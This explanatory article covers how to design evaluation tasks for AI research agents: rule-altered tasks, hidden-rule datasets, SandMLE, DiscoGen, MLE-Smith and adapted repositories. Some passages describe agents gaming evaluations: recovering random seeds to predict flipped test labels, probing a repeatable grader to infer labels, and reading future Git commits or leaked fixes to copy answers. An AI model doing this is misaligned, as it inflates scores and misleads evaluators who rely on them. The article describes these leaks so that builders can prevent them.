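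When a task changes a rule, following the old rule should lead to a definite wrong answer, so that ignoring the change can be told apart from guessing. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT had to follow instructions that reversed the usual meaning of true and false. On one measure, a model that ignored the reversal would have scored 0%, and one that guessed randomly 50%. ChatGPT scored 70 to 80%, so it had followed the new rule at least partly. On a second measure it scored only 10 to 20% in most settings, well below its results with normal instructions.

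For the step-count speedrun, a builder could describe two imaginary submissions and ask the agent which wins. One reaches the target in 3,000 steps and 20 minutes, the other in 2,900 steps and an hour. The first would win under the old rule, but the second wins under the new one. For a banned operation, the builder could show the agent several short programs and ask which are legal. These questions should state the rules in the same words as the main task, and the builder should ask them in separate sessions so that the agent doesn't get extra practice.

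An agent that fails the check may need clearer instructions, and its score on the main task is hard to interpret until the builder has tried them. Passing is less conclusive, because an agent can understand an instruction and still fail to carry it out in a harder task. GPT-4 passed the check for the drawing task, yet when drawing something complicated, it often failed to turn the object or drew a cruder version of it. For GPT-3.5, the share of valid programs fell from 99% for upright drawings to between 62% and 75% for flipped or rotated ones, although the programming language was the same. The added demand seems to have interfered with a skill the model already had.

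Builders can investigate such failures by adding an easy task under the same rules. If the agent can train a small model in the invented array language but cannot improve a large one, the language is probably not the main obstacle. Giving partial credit also helps. Sharma and Chopra counted a problem as solved only if the program passed all six tests, so their scores cannot distinguish a nearly correct program from nonsense. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which studies invented language rules, instead compares how close a model's output and a matched random string are to the correct answer.

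Human baselines show whether people can reasonably be expected to handle the altered rules. Wu and colleagues suspected that people would also do worse under unfamiliar rules if they had to hurry, but would adapt with enough time, though they did not test this. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) offers some evidence from text games in which players must discover a hidden rule. It scores knowledge of the rule separately from success in the game. People who identified the rule generally did well, and those who missed it generally could not finish efficiently. The builder of an ML task with altered rules can give human participants the same comprehension questions as the agent. If qualified people also fail them, the instructions need rewriting before anyone compares scores.

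## Building a dataset with a hidden rule

Changing the rules of a known problem leaves much of the published material useful, so a builder can go further and generate the data from scratch. In a hidden-rule dataset, a program draws the features *z* of each example, computes a label *l* from them with a function *f* that only the builders know, and adds noise, so *l* = *f*(*z*) + noise. The agent learns from labelled examples and has to predict the labels of others. A standard method may still fit these labels, so how much research the task requires depends on how the builder designs the data.

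### Features, rule and split

In a table with 150 training rows and 20 columns of random zeros and ones, any standard package will find the rule at once if the label repeats column 3. If the label is instead 1 when an odd number of columns 3, 8 and 15 hold a 1, no single column or pair of columns carries any information about the label. A decision tree, which chooses one column at a time, then has nothing to guide its first choice. But an agent that suspects an interaction can find the rule by testing all 1,140 combinations of three columns. Even if one label in ten is wrong, the right combination will match about 90% of the rows, while the best of the others will usually match fewer than 65%.

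A rule can also be impossible to learn. If it gave each of 1,000 postcodes its own arbitrary value, 150 rows could not reveal most of them. The task would then test access to a key, as with the private conventions that Tian and colleagues planted.

Meaningful column names let an agent use general knowledge, as they did with the census data, but an invented rule can make that knowledge misleading. An agent will probably expect a higher `income` to make a loan safer, and the builder may have chosen the opposite. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) describes a physics simulator in which an evaluator can control how much prior knowledge the agent receives. The builder of a table can do something similar by running the task once with meaningful names and once with neutral ones.

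Test examples can come from inside or outside the range of the training inputs. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds to test systems that recover equations from data. Every method made larger errors outside the training range, and the methods that recovered the correct equation more often tended to make smaller errors there. A test set from outside the range therefore favours an agent that found the rule over one that only fitted a smooth curve through the data.

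### How noise limits the score

Without noise, an agent can confirm a guessed rule by checking that it fits every row, which is rarely possible with real data. Adding noise prevents this, but it also limits the achievable accuracy. Suppose the builder flips each binary label with probability 0.1, independently of everything the agent can see. A prediction that follows the rule is then right with probability 0.9, and the opposite prediction with probability 0.1, so no method can have an expected accuracy above 90%.

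On 200 test items, the standard error of an expected accuracy of 90% is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. An agent that has found the exact rule will usually score between about 86% and 94%, depending on how many test labels the builder happened to flip.

Scoring two methods on the same items removes some of this uncertainty, because only the items on which they disagree affect the gap. If they disagree on 20 of the 200 items, with the first method right on 12 and the second on 8, the gap is 2 points. If the methods were equally good, the standard error of the gap would be √20 / 200, or about 2.2 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

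Noise also limits how well a model can predict numerical labels. The lowest expected squared error equals the variance of the noise. If the rule's values have a variance of 9 and the noise has a variance of 1, even the exact rule explains only 90% of the variance in the labels.

A builder who knows the rule can leave the noise out of the test labels, which is not possible with real data. The exact rule then scores 100%. According to *EvoSCM* (2026), the physics benchmark DiscoverPhysics does this by scoring agents against noise-free observations, even though the agents can receive noisy ones. The builder can also generate more test items, since extra rows of a synthetic table take almost no effort to generate. With 20,000 rows, the standard error in the example falls to 0.2 points.

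If the test labels do contain noise, the ceiling also helps detect leaked labels. An accuracy of 97% on 200 items is more than three standard errors above the 90% limit, so the agent is probably getting the labels from something other than the rule.

### Shortcuts in generated data

Most such leaks come from ordinary programming habits. If a script creates all the positive examples before the negative ones, the row number predicts the label unless the builder shuffles the rows before numbering them. The script may also leave an intermediate value from the label calculation in the table as a column. If different code draws the images for each class, the background or file size may identify the class.

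The random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, is easier to overlook. Many scripts set it to 0 or 42. An agent that has worked out the rule can see which training labels break it, then try likely seeds until one reproduces that pattern. The agent may then be able to use that seed to predict which test labels are wrong. A long random seed that never appears in the task's files prevents this.

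Test data can also leak when a generator makes several related examples, such as successive frames of one scene. A random split puts near-copies of the test images into the training set, so the builder should keep all frames of a scene in the same set.

A quick check is to train a simple model on only the details that should be irrelevant, such as row numbers, file names and file sizes. If it clearly beats always guessing the most common label, the generator is leaking information about the labels through those details.

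### SandMLE's four roles

Meta's SandMLE uses language models to build hidden-rule tasks automatically. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* presents it as a way to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. Ordinary Kaggle tasks are too slow for this. The 60 MLE-bench competitions Meta used as seeds average about 4 million samples each, and one run of an agent's code took 196 seconds on average. Shrinking the original datasets would have changed the test sets and invalidated the leaderboards, so Meta generated new data.

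A language model plays each of four roles. One seed task was to sort animal images into 23 classes of very unequal size. Its conversion into a road-repair task shows what each role does.

The Data Strategist first reduces the seed to its structure. Its prompt uses the Titanic data as an example, where a passenger's age becomes just a positive, right-skewed number. For the animal images, the Strategist kept the 23 unequal classes. It then moved the problem to a new domain, road damage in photographs taken from a moving vehicle, and added motion blur to make it harder. Its final output is a specification that includes the number of samples and the hidden rule, which it is instructed to make complex and realistic.

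The MLE Developer writes a script that generates the data. For the road task, the script draws a road surface, adds cracks or potholes, and produces sequences of one to five frames, each blurrier than the last. The edges and contrast in an image determine the severity of the damage, and the image's texture helps determine the type. Blur can change the label for minor damage to "intact". Because later frames are blurrier, an agent that works out their order can partly predict where labels have changed, so the ceiling for independent label flips does not apply. The script also uses baseline methods to compute score thresholds, which are named after Kaggle's medals.

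The MLOps Engineer writes the scorer and tests it on a dummy submission. For the road task it chose macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy across classes, so rare kinds of damage count as much as common ones. The gold threshold is 0.68. The Technical Writer then adapts the seed's description to the new story and lists the public files, leaving out the answers.

When a script fails, the system returns the error to the role that wrote it. Of 1,200 initial tasks, 912 survived this process and a final check. The check confirms that the medal thresholds are in the right order and that the dummy submission scores below gold. It catches a broken scorer, but it does not show that anyone can learn the rule from the data.

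Meta gives the size of each task as 50 to 200 training samples, but the detailed description applies that limit to the whole dataset. Average execution time fell by a factor of more than 13, to 14.3 seconds. Meta measured both execution times with code written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The small size makes single scores unreliable. The road task has 147 images in total, and the MLE Developer's prompt specifies a test set about a fifth the size of the training set. That would leave about 25 test images for 23 classes, so many classes would have one test image or none.

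The Data Strategist's prompt also gives an example gold threshold of 0.90 for a task with 10% noise. With that threshold and 25 binary test items, an agent would need 23 correct answers for gold. An agent that knew the exact rule would miss gold in about 46% of such tasks. The MLE Developer has instructions to compute thresholds from the generated test data instead, but a baseline's score on 25 items is no more reliable.

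### What training on SandMLE achieved

Meta trained three Qwen3 models on 848 of the tasks and tested them on MLE-bench-lite, 22 easier MLE-bench competitions that were not among the seeds. One medal changes the score by 4.5 percentage points, so the table gives the number of competitions in which each model won a medal. The comparison models learned by imitating Claude 4.5 Sonnet's attempts at the 60 seed tasks. ReAct and AIRA are agent programs like AIDE, and SandMLE training used only ReAct.

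| Model and agent program | Original model | After imitating Claude | After SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ReAct | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 14B, ReAct | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 30B, ReAct | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 14B, AIDE | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 30B, AIDE | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 14B, AIRA | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 30B, AIRA | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Meta reports relative gains of 20.3% to 66.9% over the imitation baseline with ReAct. The 20.3% gain reflects one additional medal for the 30B model, its sixth. No single row is convincing, but the trained model did at least as well as the original in all seven.

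The other test was MLE-Dojo, with 62 more Kaggle tasks. Its HumanRank score reflects an agent's position on the human leaderboards. With the benchmark's own agent program, the 30B model's score rose from 29.12 to 38.56, a relative gain of 32.4%, while the imitation baseline scored only 7.34. The 14B model's score rose from 9.62 to 12.55. With AIDE, the gains were smaller, from 25.99 to 28.72 for the 30B model and from 37.73 to 37.86 for the 14B model.

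These results are evidence that models learn something useful for real datasets by practicing on tiny synthetic ones. Part of what they learn may be how to produce a valid submission, which earned 0.3 of the maximum training reward of 1.0. The 30B model's rate of valid submissions with ReAct rose from 68.2% to 100%. But valid submissions can't fully explain the gains, because the 8B model's rate fell from 68.2% to 63.6% while its medals rose from three to five.

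An evaluator instead needs to know whether a model's score on these tasks predicts how well it does on real ones. A set of tasks can be good for training but poor for evaluation, because in training a few hundred useful tasks can make up for some with bad thresholds, while an evaluator has to interpret each score. The closest evidence is a comparison of four models on 64 of the synthetic tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet won 92.9% of its pairings with the others, DeepSeek-V3 39.9%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 35.6% and GPT-4o-mini 25.5%, which is the order Meta had expected. Each percentage comes from 192 pairings, so its standard error would be about 3.5 points even if the pairings were independent. The tasks therefore clearly identified the strongest model but did not separate the middle two.

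An evaluator who wanted to reuse the system would also have to change how agents get feedback. Meta's instructions for ReAct let the agent grade its submission repeatedly until it is satisfied. With 25 binary test items, an agent could change one prediction at a time and infer the correct labels from the changes in accuracy. Even with larger test sets, the tasks would not measure everything that matters in machine learning engineering. For example, a dataset of 150 samples cannot show whether an agent handles millions of samples efficiently.

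### Asking for the rule itself

SandMLE scores predictions, and an agent can predict well without finding the rule. Equation-discovery benchmarks show this because they also require a formula. On Shojaee and colleagues' materials-science problems, one system's predictions were within 10% of the correct value at every test point in 88% of cases, but it found the correct form of the equation in only 20%.

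Their benchmark has 239 problems, built in two ways to prevent models from answering from memory. For 111 of them, a program took a known physics equation and swapped its output with one of its inputs. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, gives the force between two masses from the distance between them. A transformed version would give the distance from the force, *r* = √(*Gm*₁*m*₂/*F*). The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. A chemical reaction rate might include the familiar term −*kA*, where *A* is a concentration, and an invented one such as *kA*²/(1 + *βA*⁴). GPT-4o proposed the terms and judged their novelty, and two experts checked that the results were plausible.

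Shojaee and colleagues also tested how many equations models could find by recall alone, giving them the description of each problem without the data. The best model found 7.2% of the transformed equations, and in most fields no model found any of the synthetic ones. With data, the best system found 31.5% of the transformed equations, and the best result in any field on the synthetic problems was 28.1%. The models were GPT-4o-mini and older or smaller ones, so these scores are out of date, but the test without data is still a good control for any hidden-rule task.

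A transformed equation, like a disguised competition, leaves the known answer useful, because a model can rearrange the textbook formula. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam et al., 2025) instead alters the laws themselves. Its 324 tasks draw on 12 areas of physics and place each altered law in three settings, from a bare equation to a complex system. The agent chooses its own experiments. In a gravitation task, for instance, it sets two masses and a distance and receives a force calculated from the altered law, so Newton's formula is the wrong answer.

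GPT-5 found the correct form of the law in 72.9% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 65.0%. On the hardest laws in complex systems, their scores fell to 29.9% and 13.9%. When Zheng and colleagues added noise to the measurements, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 13 to 15% even at the lowest level they tried, 0.0001. As they raised the noise further, its accuracy kept falling while its prediction error stayed fairly stable. A builder who scores the rule itself therefore has to choose the noise level more carefully than one who scores predictions.

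Access to a code interpreter helped the weaker models but slightly hurt the stronger ones. Zheng and colleagues suspect the stronger models used it to fit a formula and settled for one that was good enough, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report more recent results on the same tasks in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 66.5% in a simple agent loop and 72.1% with software that records hypotheses and the evidence for each. On the hardest laws in complex systems, the best of their three models scored only 17.6%, even with this software. All three models are small or fast, so the results don't show what the strongest current systems can do.

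Yu and colleagues also classified the errors in 243 attempts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 25.1% of them, the agent made claims that its own data did not support, and in 15.7% it kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. Both faults matter when evaluating research ability, but scoring only the agent's predictions could miss them.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) argues that most interactive physics benchmarks are too close to known science, because they change the parameters of standard laws and give the agent the relevant variables. Its 22 simulated worlds, half of them private, include forces that change over time and hidden types of particle, so the agent must work out what to measure. To succeed, an agent must both predict the motion accurately and explain the law adequately. When Yu and colleagues tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on DiscoverPhysics, it succeeded on 6.1% of first attempts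 in the simple loop and 15.2% with their software.

A familiar version of the task can show whether an agent fails because the law is strange or because the agent is bad at running experiments, as Python did for the obscure languages. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), one scene follows ordinary physics, and each of 14 others changes a single law. The designer of a table with an invented rule can likewise add a second table that has the same columns, size and noise, but labels that follow a familiar rule such as a weighted sum.

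## Generating many tasks from parameters

A builder who writes a hidden rule by hand gets one new task. With procedural generation, a program assembles each task from a short list of settings, so the same work yields many tasks. Designers of games and reinforcement learning environments generate levels this way so that a player can't succeed by memorising one. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to machine learning research. Its generator, DiscoGen, can produce about 99 billion tasks. SandMLE's language models write new code for every task, but DiscoGen recombines code and datasets that people prepared in advance, so many of its tasks are closely related. A good answer to one task may therefore also work for millions of others.

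### The seven settings of a DiscoGen task

In a DiscoGen task, the agent writes part of a machine learning algorithm and the rest of the code stays fixed. Seven settings define the task. The table explains them with an example from Goldie and colleagues, in which the algorithm has to train a system to play computer games and control simulated robots. Here, "dataset" also covers games and simulators.

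| Setting | What it decides | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task domain | The area of machine learning, and with it the codebase, metrics and available parts | On-policy reinforcement learning, where a player learns only from its own current play |
| Editable modules | The parts of the algorithm that the agent must write | The loss function and the network |
| Development datasets | The problems on which the agent can experiment | Ant, a simulated robot, and Freeway, a simplified Atari game |
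| Hidden test datasets | The problems that determine the final score | Pusher, another simulated robot, and Craftax, a survival game |
| Backend | The type of model that the modules must fit | A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next |
| Evaluation type | What earns a good score | Performance, rather than time or energy |
| Initialisation | What the editable modules contain at the start | Empty functions with specified inputs and outputs |

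The agent must write a loss function (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) and a network that turns the player's observations into actions. The optimiser, the training loop and two smaller modules remain standard. The agent can train players on Ant and Freeway within its budget and see their scores.

With the other initialisation, the editable modules start with standard code that already works. Across eight domains, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a valid solution in 92.4% of runs from standard code and 75.4% from empty functions. But the algorithms that began as standard code often stayed close to it. A builder who wants new ideas therefore has a reason to choose empty functions, even though more runs will fail.

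### Building the test after the agent finishes

MLE-bench scores an agent's model on held-out examples from the dataset that the agent worked on, so a method can do well because it suits that one dataset. DiscoGen instead uses the agent's algorithm to train new models on the hidden datasets, then scores those models. Researchers want a new optimiser or loss function to work on more than one problem, and DiscoGen's test is closer to that goal.

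DiscoGen creates each task in two stages. It first writes the files for the development datasets, with a description that does not mention the test datasets. After the agent finishes, DiscoGen builds the test code from scratch and replaces every file except the editable modules. This removes any changes the agent made to the scoring code, and it keeps the agent from finding the test files while it works, because they do not exist yet.

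An agent may still guess which datasets are hidden. DiscoGen is open source, and its domain for predicting greenhouse gases has only four datasets: carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and sulphur hexafluoride. An agent that receives methane and sulphur hexafluoride can infer that the test will use one or both of the others. The concentrations its model must predict, from 2015 to 2025, are also public, so the agent could design a model to suit carbon dioxide because it already knows how fast the concentration rose.

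### Counting the tasks

For a domain with *m* modules, *d* datasets and *b* backends, the number of possible tasks is

*N* = 2 × 3 × *b* × (2ᵐ − 1) × (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1).

The 2 is the number of initialisations and the 3 is the number of evaluation types. Each module is either editable or fixed, which gives 2ᵐ combinations. Subtracting 1 removes the combination in which every module is fixed, since it leaves the agent nothing to write.

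The last factor counts the ways to divide the datasets. Each can be a development dataset, a test dataset or unused, which gives 3ᵈ combinations. A valid task needs at least one development dataset and one test dataset. 2ᵈ combinations have no development dataset and 2ᵈ have no test dataset, so the formula subtracts 2 × 2ᵈ, or 2ᵈ⁺¹. Both counts include the combination in which every dataset is unused, so the formula adds 1 back.

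The greenhouse-gas domain has two modules, four datasets and one backend. The agent can write the model, the data processing or both, which makes 2² − 1 = 3 choices. There are 3⁴ − 2⁵ + 1 = 50 ways to divide the gases. The domain therefore has 2 × 3 × 1 × 3 × 50 = 900 tasks.

Adding a fifth gas would raise the number of divisions from 50 to 180 and the number of tasks from 900 to 3,240, but the agent would still be writing a model or a data-processing step to forecast the concentration of a gas.

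### How many tasks differ in substance

Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several players learn at once, accounts for 97.4 billion of the 99.3 billion tasks, or 98%. Its 17 environments can be divided into development, test and unused sets in almost 129 million ways. The single-player version accounts for most of the remaining tasks. The other 12 domains together have about 78 million, and the median domain has 59,622.

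An evaluator who drew 100 tasks at random from the whole collection would get about 98 from multi-agent reinforcement learning. Goldie and colleagues recommend balancing the sample across domains, which the DiscoGen software supports.

The total also depends on what counts as a different task. The table gives the total under several definitions, calculated from the numbers of modules and datasets in the 14 domains.

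| What makes two tasks different | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Any of the seven settings | 99,299,115,384 |
| The domain or the set of modules that the agent must write | 464 |
| The domain or the module, when the agent writes only one | 60 |
| The domain alone | 14 |

The figure of 464 is too low if the choice of data changes which algorithm is best, as it did in the comparison of diffusion and autoregressive models. Goldie and colleagues found that the ranking of their agents' algorithms often changed from one dataset to another within the same task. But two tasks that share all their development datasets, and differ only in whether the test includes a tenth game, will usually require the same work, so not every division of the datasets creates a new research problem.

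Goldie and colleagues also tested whether different tasks favour different agents. For each pair of tasks, they compared the rankings of three language models and the standard code. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two rankings were the same, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. The mean correlation was about 0.4, and some pairs within the same domain had negative correlations. They concluded that the results contained more than random variation and that the tasks had little redundancy.

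This is weak evidence because there were only four competitors. If the standard code always came first and the three models finished in random order behind it, the mean correlation would be 0.6. A mean of 0.4 is therefore possible even if no model is consistently better than another. Chance can also lower the correlation, since two repetitions of the same task might rank the competitors differently. Comparing such repetitions would show how far chance alone lowers the correlation below 1.

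The tasks formed clusters with similar rankings on the development datasets, but the clusters largely disappeared on the test datasets. Goldie and colleagues attribute this to the change of datasets, but rankings that vary by chance could also have this effect.

The tasks in this analysis all differed in domain or in the module the agent had to write. Most of the 99 billion tasks differ from many others only in how they divide the datasets, and the correlation of 0.4 doesn't apply to such pairs. The correlation supports the claim that DiscoGen has dozens of distinct tasks, but not that it has billions.

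### Results on DiscoBench

For evaluation, Goldie and colleagues selected a fixed set of just over 70 tasks called DiscoBench. For each domain, the set has one task per module and one in which the agent writes all the modules. They tested three open models in the same simple agent program, with three runs per task. Each run was limited to 24 hours and 80 or 100 actions.

The table gives the share of runs that produced a valid solution, and Elo ratings on the hidden datasets with 95% confidence intervals. An Elo rating summarises wins and losses against the other competitors. A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of comparisons.

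| Competitor | Valid, one module | Valid, all modules | Elo, one module | Elo, all modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard code | n/a | n/a | 1133 (1114–1153) | 1388 (1264–1575) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.3% | 40.5% | 999 (978–1020) | 1007 (926–1174) |
| Devstral 2 | 55.2% | 39.3% | 924 (900–945) | 1010 (909–1127) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 17.8% | 944 (924–966) | 595 (142–758) |

No model matched the standard code. Its 134-point lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 on single-module tasks corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons. On the tasks with all modules, its lead over the two best models corresponds to winning about 90%, though the wide intervals make that figure uncertain. The standard code still had the highest rating when Goldie and colleagues repeated most of the single-module tasks until each model had three valid solutions, so failed runs don't explain the whole gap.

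All of the models could have tied with the standard code by writing it themselves, and much of it consists of well-known algorithms. They often failed because of syntax errors, or because they hard-coded the dimensions of the development data and their code then broke on other data. DiscoBench therefore tested reliable programming as much as discovery, at least for these models.

An evaluator can make a generator's tasks harder as models improve. In the example domain, Goldie and colleagues ran all 63 combinations of the six modules, and every model's success rate fell as the number of editable modules rose. An evaluator can adjust that number to avoid tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails. But more editable modules also mean more code to write, so a lower success rate does not necessarily mean that the research is harder.

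### Tuning a prompt on 1 to 30 tasks

If DiscoGen's tasks are varied, an agent should learn more from many of them than from one. Goldie and colleagues tested this by changing the agent's prompt instead of training its model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the prompt of an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 up to 30 times, using the agent's results on generated tasks. The agent attempted the same task throughout in one version of the experiment and moved through 5, 10 or 30 tasks in the others.

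They drew the tasks from ten domains and kept four domains out of the tuning. They then ran the agent with each final prompt on DiscoBench. The table gives the agent's Elo ratings on the hidden datasets, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Tasks used for tuning | The ten tuning domains | The four other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 (940–990) | 983 (954–1011) |
| 5 | 978 (955–1002) | 994 (966–1022) |
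| 10 | 991 (967–1014) | 1000 (973–1028) |
| 30 | 1067 (1042–1093) | 1024 (995–1052) |

In the ten tuning domains, the prompt from 30 tasks was clearly better than the others. It led the prompt from one task by 102 points, which corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. The differences among the prompts from 1, 5 and 10 tasks are small enough to be due to chance.

The ratings also rise in the four other domains, but all the intervals overlap. The gain from 1 task to 30 is 41 points, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. The intervals come from resampling the final results, so they don't measure how much the ratings would change if Claude had tuned the prompts again on other random tasks. A lucky draw of tasks could make a prompt rate higher than prompts tuned on that many tasks normally would.

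The content of the prompts is consistent with a benefit from variety. Prompts based on few tasks focused on the details of those tasks, while those based on more tasks gave broader advice about machine learning. However, ratings on the development datasets in the ten tuning domains showed no trend, going from 955 to 1063, 935 and 1047 as the number of tasks increased. Scoring the agent only on datasets it could see would have produced a different ranking of the prompts.

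The experiment is good evidence that 30 tasks offer more variety than one, but it can't show whether the next 30, or the next million, would add more.

### What remains public

Goldie and colleagues acknowledge that contamination still affects evaluation with DiscoGen, though they expect less of it than with other benchmarks. In their comparison of benchmarks, they give DiscoGen only partial credit for low contamination risk. A combination of settings may be new, but its datasets are public, as are many algorithms that work on them. The image domain, for instance, includes MNIST and CIFAR-10, two of the most common datasets in machine learning.

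In the language-modelling domain, one published answer can apply to many tasks. The domain's code comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, and its editable modules are the network, the loss function and the optimiser. The agent has to write an optimiser in 2,400 of the domain's 4,200 tasks. A model that can reproduce Muon, an optimiser from the speedrun, has a good candidate for all 2,400, whichever texts DiscoGen uses for the hidden test.

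DiscoGen's tasks therefore support only the weakest claim to novelty, that no copy of the answer is public. Tasks that recombine public parts still closely resemble public tasks, just as a templated mathematics problem still uses the same method when its numbers change. Publishing the generator adds another risk because developers can train models on its tasks, which is one of its intended uses. A high score on an unseen task could then reflect practice on similar tasks, as with the puzzles that Spiesberger and colleagues studied.

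A builder can keep the generator and replace its public parts. Goldie and colleagues plan a private version of DiscoBench with datasets they have not named publicly. A builder could also use hidden-rule datasets. Each could have its own rule, so the agent would have to write an algorithm that could learn several unfamiliar rules.

### Turning existing datasets into tasks

People have to prepare each DiscoGen domain before the program can generate tasks from it. *MLE-Smith* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates more of this work. People choose existing datasets, and the system uses GPT-5 to turn them into Kaggle-style prediction tasks without further human involvement.

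GPT-5 plays three roles. The Brainstormer explores a dataset and proposes up to three tasks, each with something to predict and a metric. A table of job advertisements, for example, might support one task about salaries and another about job categories. The labels must already be in the data or follow from a fixed calculation. The Designer then writes the task description, the scorer and the code that separates training and test data. Finally, the Refactor agent rewrites everything in a common format.

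MLE-Smith checks each task in three ways. Ordinary programs confirm that the right files exist and that the scripts run. A language model reviews the task for unclear instructions, unsuitable metrics and leaked answers. An agent then attempts the task in up to ten steps, to confirm that it can get a meaningful score and that better methods score higher. This last check tests whether an agent can learn anything from the data, which SandMLE's final check does not.

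Qiang and colleagues report that MLE-Smith generated 807 tasks from 300 Kaggle datasets, and that 606 of these tasks, from 224 datasets, were fully verified. The average cost was $0.78 per task. Preparing a task took about seven minutes, not counting the agent's attempt.

To test the quality of the generated tasks, Qiang and colleagues ran eight language models on 50 of them and on 50 human-designed tasks from MLE-Dojo. The models' Elo ratings on the two sets had a correlation of 0.98. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse than the others on both sets, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The correlation for the other six models is about 0.92, which is still high.

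This doesn't mean that MLE-Smith's tasks are more alike than DiscoGen's, where the mean correlation was 0.4. That correlation is between single tasks, while Qiang and colleagues compared ratings based on 50 tasks each, which averages out much of the chance variation. If individual tasks had a correlation of 0.4, the averages of two sets of 50 would have a correlation of about 0.97.

The agreement with MLE-Dojo is good evidence that the generated tasks resemble ordinary Kaggle tasks, but not that they are novel, because a model that remembers public datasets could have an advantage on both sets of tasks. The 50 generated tasks use some well-known datasets, including UCF101, UrbanSound8K and the CNN/DailyMail news collection. MLE-Smith keeps the test labels in a private folder, but anyone can recover them by downloading the original dataset. Recovered labels are less useful in DiscoGen, because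 its agents submit an algorithm instead of predictions.

Later pipelines build on the same kind of material. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) extends MLE-Smith as part of a collection of 5,758 tasks for training agents. It warns that the quality of automatically chosen objectives can vary more, and considers past Kaggle competitions more reliable because people wrote the problems and many contestants have tried them. *MLExpert* (2026) also uses several agents to convert past competitions into training tasks. The pipeline in *AI Scientist Via Synthetic Task Scaling* goes further by choosing topics and writing the code, but still relies on real machine learning datasets. Public data can be good enough for training agents, but an evaluator who needs hidden answers would have to give such a pipeline unreleased data.

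## Choosing the codebase: new, adapted or not yet published

DiscoGen and MLE-Smith can produce new tasks with little labour, but they assemble them from public code or data. A builder who needs better-hidden answers can write a new codebase, adapt an open-source one, or use a problem that researchers or contestants are still working on. These options differ in how realistic the task is, how long the answer stays hidden and how much work they take.

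### Code written for the task

A new codebase has no earlier versions, bug reports or public copies where an agent could find the answer. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) describes this approach in reverse engineering, where agents must work out how a program behaves from its compiled form. Specialists wrote each program and its tests from scratch, following a private specification. The paper criticises an earlier benchmark because 39 of its 48 programs were slight modifications of open-source projects that agents may already know.

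New code is less realistic, however. Someone who writes a codebase for one task includes only what the task needs, usually in a consistent style. A training library with thousands of users has forgotten options, workarounds for particular hardware and several ways of doing the same thing. Researchers who want to change such a library first have to find out which parts matter. An agent that can read all of a small codebase in a few minutes skips that work.

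New code also has no users to report its faults. For the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training tasks for AI models. One researcher at an AI lab complained that many builders use AI to copy websites, and that the copies are buggy and useless for training. In a machine learning task, a fault in the data loader could limit every agent's score without anyone noticing. The builder can find some of these faults by asking a colleague to use the code for a different project before turning the code into a task.

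### Adapting an open-source repository

Open-source research code is already realistic, and it often comes with published results to improve on. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), DeltaML-Bench uses 48 research repositories in this way. An existing project also has people who know it well enough to judge a solution, while nobody outside the builder's team knows a new codebase that well. METR (2026) recruited maintainers of open-source projects by email and paid them to review AI-written changes in private copies of their repositories.

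But a repository can also contain the solution to its own task. Most projects use Git, which stores each saved version of the code, called a commit, in a hidden folder. If a builder sets the files back to an old commit, later commits may still be in that folder, where the agent can open them without internet access. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that models cheat by looking up solutions or checking out future commits. Barber and Denain also cite an example of a model looking at future commits on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

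Suppose a builder wants to use an open-source library for training image classifiers. Its contributors later doubled its speed by preparing images in advance, and the agent's task is to make it faster. Adapting the library takes four steps:

1. Choose the commit from which the agent will start.
2. Remove the history and every later version.
3. Change the interfaces on which the known answer depends.
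4. Check the installed packages for the answer.

If the builder chooses the commit just before the speed-up, the later version can serve as a reference solution, but it is public. The builder could instead take the newest commit and set a problem that the contributors have not solved. This makes an answer harder to find, but the builder then has to write the reference solution, and a contributor may publish a solution at any time.

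The builder must also decide how much working code to leave in place. When agents are given complete starting code, they tend to stay close to it, as they did in DiscoGen. But Goldie and colleagues argue that asking agents to write an entire codebase mostly measures software engineering. The builder can avoid both problems by removing one component and keeping the rest.

Removing the history takes care. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that a multilingual set of bug-fixing tasks removed the link to the online repository but left the later commits on disk. Agents could use the number of a proposed change, given in the task description, to find the official fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) warns that later work can also remain in other branches, in tags (named versions) and in Git's log of previous positions.

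*Claw-SWE-Bench* compares the scores of eight models on 300 tasks before and after a cleanup that removed leaked bug fixes. No model scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 dropped by 8 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2. A 2-point drop is only six tasks and could be chance, but the larger drops suggest that some models had used the leaked fixes. Research tasks may be affected differently, since copying a bug fix is easier than adapting a new training method.

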